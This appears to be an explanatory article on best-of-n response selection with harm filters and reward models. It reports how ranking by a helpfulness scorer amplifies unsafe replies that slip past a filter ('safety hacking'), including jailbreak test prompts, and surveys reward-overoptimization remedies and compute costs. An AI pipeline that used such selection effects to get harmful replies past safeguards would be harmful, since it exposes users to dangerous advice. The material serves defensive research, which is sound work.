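Both bounds hold for every $t$, so one can use whichever value makes them tightest.

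Suppose 1% of draws are unsafe replies that pass the filter and outscore every possible safe reply. If $t$ is the highest score a safe reply can get, then $S(t) = 0$, $U(t) = 0.01$ and the lower bound is $1-0.99^n$. An unsafe reply therefore wins at least about 15% of the time with 16 candidates, 63% with 100 and 99% with 500.

The filter's average accuracy appears in neither formula. Two invented systems show how misleading it can be:

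| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Draws that are unsafe and pass | 2% | 40% |
| Draws that are safe and pass | 90% | 50% |
| Draws that are unsafe, pass and score above $t$ | 2% | 0.1% |
| Draws that are safe, pass and score above $t$ | 0.1% | 2% |
| Unsafe share of passed replies | 2.2% | 44% |
| Chance that an unsafe reply wins with 64 candidates | At least 68% | At most 32% |

System 1 has by far the better filter, but it is more dangerous with 64 candidates because nearly all of its highest helpfulness scores go to unsafe replies.

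Wachi and colleagues also prove that making both scorers more accurate on average doesn't rule out an unsafe reply winning. Their example has only two possible replies. The model writes the unsafe one with small probability $\varepsilon$, and that reply narrowly passes the filter and gets a helpfulness score slightly higher than it deserves. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the average error of both scorers shrinks towards zero, but the unsafe reply still wins whenever it appears among the $n$ samples, which happens with probability $1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$. Even a tiny overrating is enough, because the ranking depends only on the order of the scores.

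The risk in this example is lower when the system draws few candidates. If $\varepsilon$ is one in 10,000, the unsafe reply wins 0.6% of the time with 64 candidates, and it takes about 30,000 candidates for it to win 95% of the time. As with any best-of-n system, the risk is at most n times the chance that a single draw is unsafe and passes.

As n grows, the probability that an unsafe reply wins approaches 1 if there are score cutoffs, rising with n, above which the expected number of safe replies that passed the filter approaches zero while the expected number of unsafe ones grows without limit. This happens when true helpfulness stays within a fixed range and the scorer's errors are normally distributed, with a wider spread for unsafe passed replies than for safe ones. The largest of $m$ normal errors with standard deviation $\sigma$ is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$, so the group with the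 larger $\sigma$ eventually produces the highest score. Making unsafe replies 100 times rarer only delays this, because it subtracts a constant 4.6 from $\log m$.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso show that selection keeps helping when errors have light tails and are independent of true quality. Their result does not apply here because the size of the errors depends on whether the reply is safe.

### A simulation with known answers

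Wachi and colleagues first tested the theory on simulated replies, whose true safety they could set. Of these replies, 39% are safe and pass the filter, 1% are unsafe and pass, and the filter rejects the remaining 60%. Among replies that pass, safe ones have a true helpfulness of 0.8 and unsafe ones 0.2. The helpfulness scorer adds normally distributed error to these values, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe replies and 1.0 for unsafe ones.

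Increasing the number of candidates from one to 8,192 raised the unsafe share of returned replies from 2.3% to 99.96% and lowered average true helpfulness from 0.786 to 0.200. Choosing at random among the replies that passed the filter kept the unsafe share near 2.3%, so the additional candidates did harm only when the replies were ranked.

The result depends on the errors being unequal. When the team reduced the standard deviation for unsafe replies to 0.2, safety hacking disappeared by n = 32, because a safe reply then almost always had the highest score. With a standard deviation of 0.6, the rate of safety hacking was 69.7% at n = 8,192.

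Few operators would draw 8,192 replies to one prompt. The same distributions imply a rate of about 3% with 16 candidates, 10% with 64 and 29% with 256. Even in this simulation, which was built to show the effect, the risk is barely higher with 16 candidates than with one, but about four times as high with 64.

### The test on a language model

For the main experiment, the team took 714 test prompts from JailbreakBench, HarmBench and AdvBench, three collections of harmful requests. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 replies to each prompt. Llama Guard 3 filtered the replies, passing only those with a safe score of at least 0.95. A preference model then ranked the passed replies by helpfulness, and the HarmBench classifier judged whether the top-ranked reply was harmful. A "safety hack" here is a top-ranked reply that Llama Guard passed and the HarmBench classifier flagged.

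The team compared two rankers using the same candidates, filter decisions and harm labels. As the number of candidates grew from one to 256, the safety hacking rate rose from 9.1% to 13.4% with the Beaver reward model but fell from 9.1% to 6.8% with a Skywork preference model. These rates exclude prompts on which the system abstained.

An unsafe reply can win in two ways. Either no safe candidate passed the filter, so the ranker had only unsafe replies to choose from, or a safe one passed and an unsafe one outscored it. Wachi and colleagues counted the two cases separately:

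| Filter and ranker | Rate at n = 1 | Only unsafe replies passed, n = 256 | Unsafe outscored safe, n = 256 | Total, n = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, Beaver | 9.1% | 1.6% | 11.7% | 13.4% |
| Llama Guard 3, Skywork | 9.1% | 1.6% | 5.3% | 6.8% |
| ShieldGemma 2B, Beaver | 12.1% | 1.0% | 13.8% | 14.8% |

(Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

With one candidate there is nothing to rank, so every hack is of the first kind, where no safe reply was available. Drawing more candidates nearly eliminates these hacks, because at least one candidate is usually safe. This is the intended benefit of best-of-n. With Beaver, unsafe replies outranked safe ones often enough to more than cancel this benefit, while with Skywork they cancelled only part of it.

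The ShieldGemma result is fairly weak confirmation, because the rate rose by 2.7 percentage points and the standard errors of the two rates are 1.0 and 1.3 points. The comparison uses the same prompts at both values of n, so it is probably more precise than those errors imply, but Wachi and colleagues treat it only as support for the general pattern.

GPT-5 mini also graded the winners, with a rubric that gives no credit to unsafe or useless replies. As n grew, Beaver's score for the winners rose while GPT-5 mini's grade fell.

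### Why one ranker made things worse

The Beaver reward model probably ranks some unsafe replies highly because it learned to score helpfulness alone. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers rank pairs of replies separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained the Beaver reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings. In one of their examples, a user asks how to become a serial killer. The reply that complies ranks higher for helpfulness than the refusal, so the cost model has to penalize it.

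A helpfulness scorer built this way will often score a harmful answer higher than a refusal. *RewardBench* (2024) tests whether a scorer gives the better of two replies the higher score. The Beaver reward model did so on 29.4% of the safety items, where guessing would give 50%. On dangerous requests, it scored the refusal higher only 3% of the time, compared with 99% for the cost model.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that the Skywork model, a general preference scorer, got 96.7% on the safety part of RewardBench 2. Beaver took a different test, so the percentages aren't comparable, but Skywork did far better than guessing and Beaver did worse than guessing. The helpfulness scores in the main experiment fit this account. Among replies that passed the filter, unsafe ones got a disproportionate share of Beaver's highest scores, and safe ones got a disproportionate share of Skywork's.

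When harm and helpfulness have separate scorers, the filter is the only protection against harmful replies. A ranker that also gives harmful replies low scores catches some that the filter misses. In this experiment, switching to such a ranker halved the rate of harmful replies at n = 256 without any change to the filter. The switch might also lead to more refusals of harmless requests, but the experiment did not measure this because it included no harmless requests.

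### A rule that limits amplification

Wachi and colleagues also tested a selection rule that can spread its choice over several high-scoring candidates instead of always returning the top one. It belongs to a family of methods called pessimistic selection. The system draws and filters candidates as before, and limits every helpfulness score to a fixed range so that no extreme value can dominate. It then returns one of the passed candidates at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights

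$$w_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{r_i - \lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $r_i$ is the candidate's limited score, $\beta$ sets how cautious the rule is, and the system chooses $\lambda$ so that the weights average 1. Suppose four candidates pass with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4. With $\beta = 1$, $\lambda$ is 1.67, and the system returns them with probabilities of 0%, 8%, 33% and 58%. With $\beta = 4$, the probabilities are 16%, 22%, 28% and 34%, which is closer to a random choice. With $\beta = 0.25$, the system always returns the top candidate, as in plain best-of-n.

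If $R$ is the width of the score range and $\kappa$ is the filter floor, the probability of returning an unsafe reply is at most

$$\kappa + \sqrt{\frac{R}{\beta}\,\kappa(1-\kappa)}$$

This limit doesn't depend on n, so an operator can draw more candidates without raising it. But it can be loose: in the simulation, with $\kappa = 2.5\%$, $R = 4$ and $\beta = 1$, it allows a rate of 34%. A step in the proof gives a tighter limit here. No weight can exceed $1 + R/\beta$, so the rule can multiply the unsafe share by at most 5, to 12.5%. The measured rate was between 1.5% and 2.4% at every n up to 8,192, with average true helpfulness near 0.79. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.02 raised the rate at 8,192 candidates to 15.2%, because the rule then behaved more like plain selection.

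With the language model and the Beaver ranker, the rule also kept the rate closer to that of a random choice. With Skywork it did worse than plain selection, returning an unsafe reply 8.7% of the time at n = 256, compared with 6.8%. This can happen because the more general bound behind the rule limits how far ranking can move the unsafe share from the floor in either direction. When the ranker favors safe replies, a rule that limits the ranking's effect also limits the improvement. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) similarly criticizes a related rule for general preference scorers as too conservative in practice, because it passes over replies that really are better.

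An operator therefore needs to know whether the ranker favors safe or unsafe replies before deciding whether to restrain it. If the operator does not know, the rule guards against the possibility that the ranker behaves like Beaver. The rule cannot correct the filter's errors, because even a random choice among the replies that pass returns unsafe ones at the rate $\kappa$.

### Harm as another classifier judged it

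The 9.1% and 13.4% figures measure disagreements between two classifiers. Wachi and colleagues say they don't treat the HarmBench labels as the truth, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) supports that caution. It compared four automated judges, including the HarmBench classifier and Llama Guard 3, with human labels on replies to harmful requests, most of them produced by jailbreaks. On samples with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges did little better than chance. For requests sent without a jailbreak, the HarmBench classifier matched the human labels on 45% of replies from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

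Those figures are too pessimistic to apply directly here. People labelled only replies that another judge had flagged as harmful, so the sample left out most of the obvious refusals, which are easy to judge. But even a small error rate matters when most replies that pass the filter are harmless. If HarmBench wrongly flagged 5% of harmless replies, about half of the 9.1% would be false alarms.

False alarms that were equally common among all harmless replies would inflate both ends of the comparison and could not produce a rise. They could produce one if Beaver gives high scores to the same harmless replies that HarmBench flags, such as those that sound compliant but contain nothing dangerous. The true rate could also be higher than measured, because a harmful reply that both Llama Guard and HarmBench missed never counted as a hack. Human judgments would settle much of this with little effort.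 At n = 256, each ranker has one winner per prompt, so labelling every winner for both rankers would take at most 1,428 judgments.

### Why the measured rise was small

The limit theorem predicts that an unsafe reply is certain to win as the number of samples grows, which is consistent with the experiment's increase of only 4.3 percentage points, or roughly 30 of 714 prompts. The theorem applies to a single prompt on which unsafe replies that pass the filter dominate the highest scores. If only a tenth of prompts are like this, the theorem guarantees an overall unsafe rate of only 10% in the limit. In the ShieldGemma run, both safe and unsafe replies passed on about 39% of the prompts that got an answer, and an unsafe reply won on 35% of those. On most answered prompts, therefore, the ranker didn't have to choose between safe and unsafe replies. A sample of 256 replies is also too small to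 show which group would supply the highest scores among many thousands.

Every prompt was a harmful request, so the rates don't apply to ordinary traffic, where the model writes far fewer unsafe replies. An operator would usually want the model to refuse such requests anyway. The design is more useful for harmless questions that have some dangerous answers, like the one about the wasp nest, but the experiment did not test those.

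The evidence also comes from one base model and one research group. Wachi and colleagues released the paper on August 24, 2026, and no replication or published reply seems to have appeared by early December. The dependence on the ranker is the most convincing finding, because the two runs differed only in the ranker. The size of the effect could be quite different for another model or filter.

Without waiting for a replication, an operator can check for the problem by having people review the passed replies ranked most helpful. For a system with 64 candidates, these are roughly the top 1/64 of passed replies to each prompt. If reviewers find a larger share of unsafe replies there than among passed replies in general, the ranking is amplifying the filter's mistakes.

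## Selection rules that limit overoptimization

In plain best-of-n, the number of candidates, n, determines both how many replies the system can choose from and how much the choice depends on the scorer. An operator who raises n to find more safe replies therefore also gives the scorer's mistakes more influence. Some remedies keep the method and choose n carefully, while others change the selection rule or the scores. Researchers have tested nearly all of these remedies on general quality or reasoning, and very few on harm.

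### Stopping at the right n

The simplest remedy is to stop adding candidates before the true score starts to fall. Khalaf and colleagues study when there is a single best stopping point. Let $r(u)$ be the true score of the reply at percentile $u$ of the proxy ranking. The average true score of best-of-n then changes with n at the rate

$$\int_0^1 r'(u)\,u^n \log\frac{1}{u}\,du$$

As n grows, the factor $u^n$ shifts weight towards the top of the ranking. If the true score rises up to some percentile and falls after it, the rate at which the average true score changes with n can go from positive to negative only once, so the average has at most one peak.

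The paper states its theorem for any bounded true score, which is too general. Suppose the true score is 1 below the 50th percentile and between the 80th and the 99th, and 0 elsewhere. The average is then 0.69 for one candidate, 0.58 for three, 0.82 for 16 and 0.60 for 50, so it turns twice. The result does hold when the true score itself turns at most once along the proxy ranking. In that case the curve has one of four shapes, shown here with invented true scores:

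| Shape | True score at percentile $u$ | n = 1 | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | $u$ | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Reward hacking | $u - u^{20}$ | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Reward grokking | $1 - u + u^{20}$ | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Immediate decline | $1 - u$ | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

The third shape is awkward for an operator, because a test with four candidates would suggest abandoning a scorer that works well with 64.

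HedgeTune, the paper's tuning procedure, starts from a set of replies that have both a proxy score and a true score. It converts the proxy scores to percentiles and searches for the n at which

$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1 + n\log u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0$$

The bracket is negative below the percentile $e^{-1/n}$ and positive above it, because a slightly larger n moves probability from replies below that point to replies above it. For n = 16, that point is the 94th percentile. In the second row of the table, the solution is n = 4.47, which HedgeTune rounds to 4.

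The procedure needs true scores because the proxy score has no peak. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from a language model judge or from a scorer too expensive to run on every request, though neither would reveal mistakes it shares with the proxy. For plain best-of-n, an operator with these scores could just as easily calculate the average true score at every n and pick the n with the highest, without assuming a single peak.

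In one experiment, the team drew 60,000 replies to a single summarization prompt and made the proxy score wrong only near the top of the ranking. Even when the proxy misranked only the top 5%, a tuned version of the softer rule described below scored about 10% higher than plain best-of-n with roughly 50 or more candidates. A second experiment used small proxy scorers and a gold scorer for general quality. When the gold score had a peak, tuning found it. When a proxy always disagreed with the gold scorer, the best setting ignored the proxy.

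Neither experiment involved harm. To tune n against rare harmful replies, an operator would need many labels near the top of the ranking. At n = 64 the dividing point is at about the 98.5th percentile, so only about 15 of 1,000 random replies would be above it. The labels would also have to cover the prompts that attackers use, since results on those prompts may peak at a different n. *Whether or Where?* likewise describes its test of the highest scores as a pre-deployment audit that requires independent true labels, partly because the same test could help someone exploit a weak scorer.

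### Softer selection

Soft best-of-n spreads the choice over several candidates. It returns candidate $i$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{\lambda r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\lambda r_j}}$$

where $r_i$ is the candidate's score. At $\lambda = 0$ the system picks at random, which is the same as drawing one reply, and as $\lambda$ grows the rule approaches plain best-of-n. (The original paper, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, divides the score by its $\lambda$, so a large value there means gentler selection.)

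In the example of the barking dog, a harm cutoff of 0.3 left three candidates, and the most helpful-looking one was to toss the dog some grapes. Soft selection on the helpfulness scores gives:

| Candidate | Helpfulness score | λ = 2 | λ = 10 | Plain best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss the dog some grapes | 0.85 | 48% | 67% | 100% |
| Keep a log and talk to the neighbour | 0.78 | 42% | 33% | 0% |
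| Decline to answer | 0.05 | 10% | 0.02% | 0% |

At $\lambda = 2$ the user gets the dangerous advice about half as often and a needless refusal 10% of the time. Softening helps here because a safe reply scores nearly as well as the dangerous one. But it can also do damage. With no filter, applying the same rule to the harm scores of all four original candidates at $\lambda = 2$ would return the air horn reply about 8% of the time, even though the scorer had rated it harmful.

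*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that how likely best-of-n is to find a rare exploit depends on the exploit's probability in the base model and the number of draws. Soft selection makes the number of draws matter less. If scores lie between 0 and 1, it can make a reply at most $e^\lambda$ times as likely as in a single draw, however many candidates there are. At $\lambda = 2$ that limit is 7.4, whereas best-of-64 can make a reply up to 64 times as likely.

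As n grows with $\lambda$ fixed, soft best-of-n approaches the tilted policy. The original paper proves that the KL divergence between the two is at most $\sinh^2(\lambda/2)/n$ for scores between 0 and 1. With 16 candidates, this bound is 0.086 at $\lambda = 2$, which guarantees a close match, but 344 at $\lambda = 10$, which is too large to be useful. The paper supports the theory with a toy example but does not test it on language models.

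Choosing $\lambda$ also requires true scores. Khalaf and colleagues show that the best value is the one at which returned replies with higher proxy percentiles no longer tend to have higher true scores.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (November 2026) tested soft selection on models that turn images and instructions into robot actions, with one score for safety and another for the task. With 75 candidates, no single selection strength was best on both measures under every type of scoring error, and the paper calls the benefit modest. The harm was unsafe movement, so the result may not carry over to text.

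### Drawing a random number of candidates

Best-of-Poisson, also from Khalaf and colleagues, returns the top-scored candidate, as plain best-of-n does, but varies n. For each prompt, the system draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, adds one and samples that many candidates, for an average of $\mu + 1$. The method is appealing because adjusting $\mu$ alone gives almost exactly the range of tilted policies. It doesn't prevent overoptimization by itself. In the experiments, its true score peaked and then fell as $\mu$ grew, as with plain best-of-n, so $\mu$ needs tuning too.

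For a harm scorer, the random n is a disadvantage. With a perfect scorer and a harmful share $p$, the chance of returning a harmful reply is

$$p\,e^{-\mu(1-p)}$$

Matching the average percentile of best-of-4 requires $\mu$ of about 3.67, or 4.67 candidates on average. At $p = 0.3$ the risk is then 2.3%, compared with 0.8% for best-of-4, despite the larger average number of replies. The difference comes from prompts that happen to get only one or two candidates. Setting a minimum number of candidates would reduce this risk, but the result would follow the tilted policy less closely.

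### Pessimism

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how much true quality a system must lose because its scorer is imperfect. They measure the scorer's error by $\varepsilon$, the square root of its average squared error on the base model's own replies. Let scores run from 0 to $R$. Leaving out constant factors, the loss of best-of-n compared with an ideal policy is at most

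$$\frac{R\,C\log(R/\varepsilon)}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{n}$$

Here $C$, the coverage, measures how rare the ideal policy's replies are in the base model. If the ideal policy returned only the best 5% of replies, $C$ would be 20. The first term falls as $n$ grows, because the candidates are more likely to include a good reply. The second rises because a larger $n$ can amplify the scorer's errors. Best-of-n makes no reply more than $n$ times as likely as under the base model, so the average squared error among the winners can be up to $n$ times $\varepsilon^2$, and its square root up to $\sqrt{n}$ times $\varepsilon$.

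Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is close to optimal if the ideal policy never makes any reply enormously more likely than the base model does. Otherwise, even with the best n, the loss can be proportional to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, while a better rule would make it proportional to $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$, again ignoring constants, those losses are 0.01 and 0.001. Tasks where a reply is either right or wrong meet the condition for near-optimality. A yes-or-no judgment of harm would too, so in theory a carefully tuned best-of-n loses little there.

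Their alternative penalizes the $\chi^2$ divergence from the base model, which grows much faster than the KL divergence when a reply becomes far more likely. Under this penalty, a reply's weight is zero up to a cutoff $\lambda$ and then rises linearly, with a smaller slope when $\beta$ is larger. Wachi and colleagues later applied the same weighting to filtered candidates.

The system draws n replies to set $\lambda$. It then goes through a second set of replies one at a time and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. If it accepts none, it returns one spare reply. The experiments reused the first set to save samples.

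For scores from 0 to 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, no reply can become more than 11 times as likely. The tilted policy, which uses an exponential weight, could in principle multiply a reply's probability by up to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Once n is large enough, the loss with the linear rule is at most about

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{C} + \beta C + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}$$

This bound does not depend on n, so adding candidates cannpush the loss above it. Performance can still decline somewhat as n grows if it starts out better than the bound.

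The tests covered mathematics and multiple-choice science questions, with only a preliminary study of general helpfulness. With Phi-3-Mini as the base model, 8,192 candidates and the smallest scorer, plain best-of-n lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 5.6% compared with a single reply, while the pessimistic rule raised it by 0.9%. With the largest scorer, plain best-of-n did slightly better, raising accuracy by 13.1% compared with 12.4% for the pessimistic rule. Many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison favored the pessimistic rule because the team used the best $\beta$ in each case but kept best-of-n at 8,192 candidates. A smaller n might have avoided much of the decline.

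Sriraman and Block propose another variant for systems that aim for a high true win rate instead of a high average score. They prove that it removes overoptimization and still achieves the best possible win rate, but say it may be too conservative in practice.

### When safe replies are rare

A limit on how far selection can raise a reply's probability also applies to safe replies, which matters for harm. In this invented case, a scorer rates replies from 0 to 1, where 1 is safest. It gives 0 to nearly all harmful replies and 0.9 to safe ones, but it gives 1 to a rare kind of harmful reply that makes up one draw in 10,000. On an ordinary risky prompt, half the draws are harmful. Under a jailbreak, 95% are. With 64 candidates, the chances of returning a harmful reply that the scorer recognized and one that it missed are:

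| Rule | Half harmful: recognized / missed | 95% harmful: recognized / missed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain best-of-64 | 0% / 0.64% | 3.8% / 0.64% |
| Soft, λ = 10 | 0.01% / 0.05% | 4% / 0.3% |
| Soft, λ = 2 | 14% / 0.02% | 77% / 0.06% |
| Linear weights, β = 0.2 | 0% / 0.02% | 74% / 0.06% |

On the first prompt, the linear rule is clearly the best. It discards every reply the scorer recognizes as harmful and barely raises the probability of the harmful reply the scorer misses. Under the jailbreak, the rule returns a recognized harmful reply about three times out of four, because it can't make the scarce safe replies more than six times as likely.

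Gentle selection therefore needs a filter before it. If the system discards every response that scores below 0.5 and abstains when none pass, soft selection at $\lambda = 2$ returns no harm that the scorer recognizes. Under the jailbreak, its rate of returning harm that the scorer misses is about 0.2%, which is close to the floor set by the filter, compared with 0.64% for plain best-of-64.

### Penalizing unfamiliar replies

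The linear rule limits the advantage of every high-scoring reply by the same formula, whether or not the score is reliable. *From Curiosity to Caution* (April 2026) instead proposes lowering the scores of replies unlike those the base model usually writes, on the theory that scorers make their worst mistakes on unusual text.

The method reads the scorer's internal representation of a reply, which is a list of numbers from one of its middle layers. A second, smaller network learns to predict that representation from the text, using ordinary replies from the base model. On similar text its predictions are good, and on strange text they are worse. The system subtracts the prediction error from the score:

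$$r_{\text{cautious}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\lVert P(x,y) - T(x,y)\rVert^2$$

$T$ is the scorer's actual representation, and $P$ is the smaller network's prediction of it. The system returns the candidate with the highest adjusted score. Training the smaller network requires only prompts and sampled replies, not labels, though choosing $\lambda$ well would still require some labels.

In the tests, Llama-3.2-3B wrote up to 512 candidates, and a small open preference model scored them. The predictor trained only on replies to GSM8K problems. Each cell gives the peak accuracy in percent, followed by the accuracy at 512 candidates:

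| Test set | Scorer alone | Scorer with caution | Caution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

Caution greatly reduced the decline at large n. But on the two harder sets, the best policy was to ignore the scorer and return the most familiar reply, so the experiment partly shows how bad the scorer was on those sets. Some of the gain may also come from formatting. In one of the paper's examples, the highest-scoring of 1,000 replies was long, wrong and not in the requested format. Caution moved it to 996th and moved a correct reply in the right format from 976th to first.

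The method worked much worse when the target was a network with random weights instead of the scorer's own representation. It also worked much worse when the predictor was too good, because the predictor could then predict unfamiliar replies as well.

The paper predicts similar results for safety but tests only reasoning, and the prediction may not hold. Advice to give a dog grapes is dangerous but ordinary in style, so its prediction error would probably be low. A stock refusal is even more familiar, so a penalty on unusual text could add to a harm scorer's preference for refusals. The penalty would protect against rare harmful replies only if prediction error were high on the ones the scorer misses. An operator could check this with a labelled set of such misses.

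### Adapting to the shape of the scores

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, argue that no fixed degree of caution suits every prompt. Their method uses the candidates' scores to choose between soft best-of-n and a rule close to the linear one. It relies on a number $\kappa$, which is large when many replies score close to the maximum. They call this a heavy tail, but the term describes the proxy scores and doesn't imply that the scorer's errors are heavy-tailed.

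With scores scaled from 0 to 1 and sorted from the highest, $r_{(1)}$, downwards, the estimate from the top $K$ is

$$\hat\kappa = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\frac{1-r_{(K+1)}}{1-r_{(i)}}$$

The system then calculates $\alpha = 1 + \hat\kappa/(\hat\kappa + \kappa_0)$, where $\kappa_0$ is a typical value across prompts, and picks a candidate with probability proportional to

$$\left(1 + (\alpha-1)\frac{r}{\lambda}\right)^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

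Near $\alpha = 1$ this is the exponential weight of soft best-of-n, and at $\alpha = 2$ it is linear.

With $K = 4$ and $\kappa_0 = 0.7$, top five scores of 0.90, 0.89, 0.88, 0.87 and 0.86 give $\hat\kappa = 0.20$ and $\alpha = 1.22$, so the system selects fairly aggressively. Scores of 0.999, 0.99, 0.97, 0.93 and 0.86 give $\hat\kappa = 2.45$ and $\alpha = 1.78$, so it selects more cautiously. The reasoning is that when high scores are rare, a cautious rule would often pass over them, and when they are plentiful, aggressive selection mostly acts on small differences at the very top, where scores are least reliable.

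Hsu and colleagues tested the method on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and general helpfulness, but not on harm, using four scorers and up to 1,024 candidates. It reached higher true scores than the pessimistic rule and avoided the decline that plain and soft best-of-n showed at large numbers of candidates. They warn that the estimate is noisy below about 50 candidates. With 16 candidates, their setting for $K$ is 4, so the choice of rule depends on five scores.

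A more basic problem for a harm scorer is that the shape of the scores can't distinguish rare safe replies from the scorer's mistakes. Under a jailbreak, most candidates may get low safety scores and one or two a fairly high one. The method then selects aggressively, which is right if the high scorers are safe and wrong if the scorer has misjudged them. Even at its most cautious, the rule gives a reply that scores 0 some chance of being selected, so it needs a filter as much as soft selection does.

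### Several scorers

If one scorer overrates a reply, others may not. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five preference models on the same data with different random seeds and compared three ways to combine their scores: taking the average, taking the lowest score, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average to penalize disagreement.

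Suppose five scorers rate one reply's safety at 0.95, 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.20, and all rate another's between 0.70 and 0.75. Selecting by average score picks the first reply, at 0.78 against 0.72, while selecting by lowest score picks the second. With the variance penalty, a weight of 0.5 still picks the first reply, but a weight of 1 picks the second.

A 7-billion-parameter gold scorer supplied the training labels and judged the responses selected from up to 12,500 candidates. With clean labels, all three selection rules (the average score, the lowest score and the variance penalty) achieved final gold scores up to about 30% higher than a single scorer did on average. When the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people, the gain rose to as much as 75%. With the flipped labels, the average overoptimized, while the lowest score and the variance penalty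 showed no decline. The experiment measured general quality on ordinary instructions.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?*. They used real human preferences about helpfulness and summaries, plus a test of factual consistency, and varied both the scorers' pretraining (the long first stage in which a model learns from general text) and their later training on preferences. Scorers with different pretraining disagreed more, choosing a different best-of-16 winner over half the time, and made better ensembles. For summaries, the largest single scorers had an average win rate of 85.3% over the base model, compared with 87.3% for ensembles with shared pretraining and 90% for ensembles with different pretraining. Taking the lowest score was generally worse than the other ways of combining scores.

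All the ensemble members still shared some mistakes. After reinforcement learning against a helpfulness ensemble, about half of the replies contained lists, up from roughly 8% in the preference data, and summaries doubled in length. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that an ensemble captures uncertainty about borderline cases well, but its members can all be wrong in the same direction on outputs far from the training data. These failures appeared in reinforcement learning, which usually moves a model much further than best-of-64 does, so the effect on selection may be smaller.

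The team also found that the lowest of five preference models' scores may simply come from the model whose scores all run low, since only the differences between a model's scores for the same prompt have meaning. To correct for this, they added a term to the loss that keeps each pair's scores near zero. Harm classifiers trained on individually labelled replies don't need this correction.

Later work has mostly reduced the computation that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gives one shared network several small output layers and takes the lowest of their scores. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes other approaches, such as giving each member its own small set of added weights, averaging the weights of several scorers into one, or routing each reply to specialized parts of a network. Because the members in these designs share most of a network, the pretraining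 results suggest that they will also share more mistakes. The tests used general preference scorers.

Adding more members has a limit that depends on how much the errors overlap. If each scorer's errors have variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair of scorers has correlation $\rho$, the error of the average of $k$ scorers has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, five scorers reduce the variance by 40%, and infinitely many would reduce it by only 50%. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) distinguishes between two kinds of shared error. Errors that affect all replies to a prompt equally don't change which reply is selected. But if all scorers overrate the same particular reply, averaging doesn't remove the error, and that reply can still be selected because of it.

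For rare harmful replies, even the correlations between pairs of filters don't determine how often all the filters fail together. Suppose three harm filters each miss 10% of harmful replies, and every pair misses 1% together, exactly as if they were independent. A system that requires all three to approve a reply could still let through anywhere from zero to 1% of harmful replies. To measure the actual rate, an operator has to collect harmful replies, including ones from attacks, and count how many get past all three filters.

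## Computing cost and delay

Every extra candidate takes computing time to generate and score, whether or not it makes the returned reply safer. A language model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token it reads or writes. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) bases its cost model of AI services on the same rule.

Let $N_b$ be the number of parameters in the base model, $N_s$ the number in the scorer, $P$ the length of the prompt in tokens and $L$ the length of each reply. The number of operations for best-of-n is then

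$$2N_b\,(P + nL) + 2N_s\,n\,(P + L)$$

The base model reads the prompt once and writes n replies. The scorer reads the prompt again with each reply. For a base model with 8 billion parameters, a 200-token prompt and 500-token replies, the formula gives:

| System | Operations, in trillions | Compared with one unscored reply |
|---|---|---|
| One unscored reply | 11.2 | 1 |
| One reply, 1-billion-parameter scorer | 12.6 | 1.1 |
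| 4 candidates, same scorer | 40.8 | 3.6 |
| 16 candidates, same scorer | 153.6 | 13.7 |
| 64 candidates, same scorer | 604.8 | 54 |
| 16 candidates, 8-billion-parameter scorer | 310.4 | 27.7 |

Generating and scoring 16 candidates takes less than 16 times the computation of one unscored reply because the base model reads the prompt only once. Software that reread the prompt for every candidate would need about 202 trillion operations, 18 times as many as one unscored reply. The small scorer accounts for 15% of the total. A scorer as large as the base model would use more computation than generating the candidates does, because it would read the prompt 16 times.

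The formula leaves out attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the ones before it. Attention is a small part of the computation for texts this short, but its share grows with length. Some large models use only part of their parameters for each token, and for those models $N_b$ is the number of parameters used per token.

### Delay

Sixteen candidates need not take 16 times as long as one, because a server can write them side by side. To write the next token, a GPU has to read all the model's parameters from memory and then do the arithmetic for every reply in the batch. In Erdil's simplest case these two jobs overlap, so the time per token is whichever is longer:

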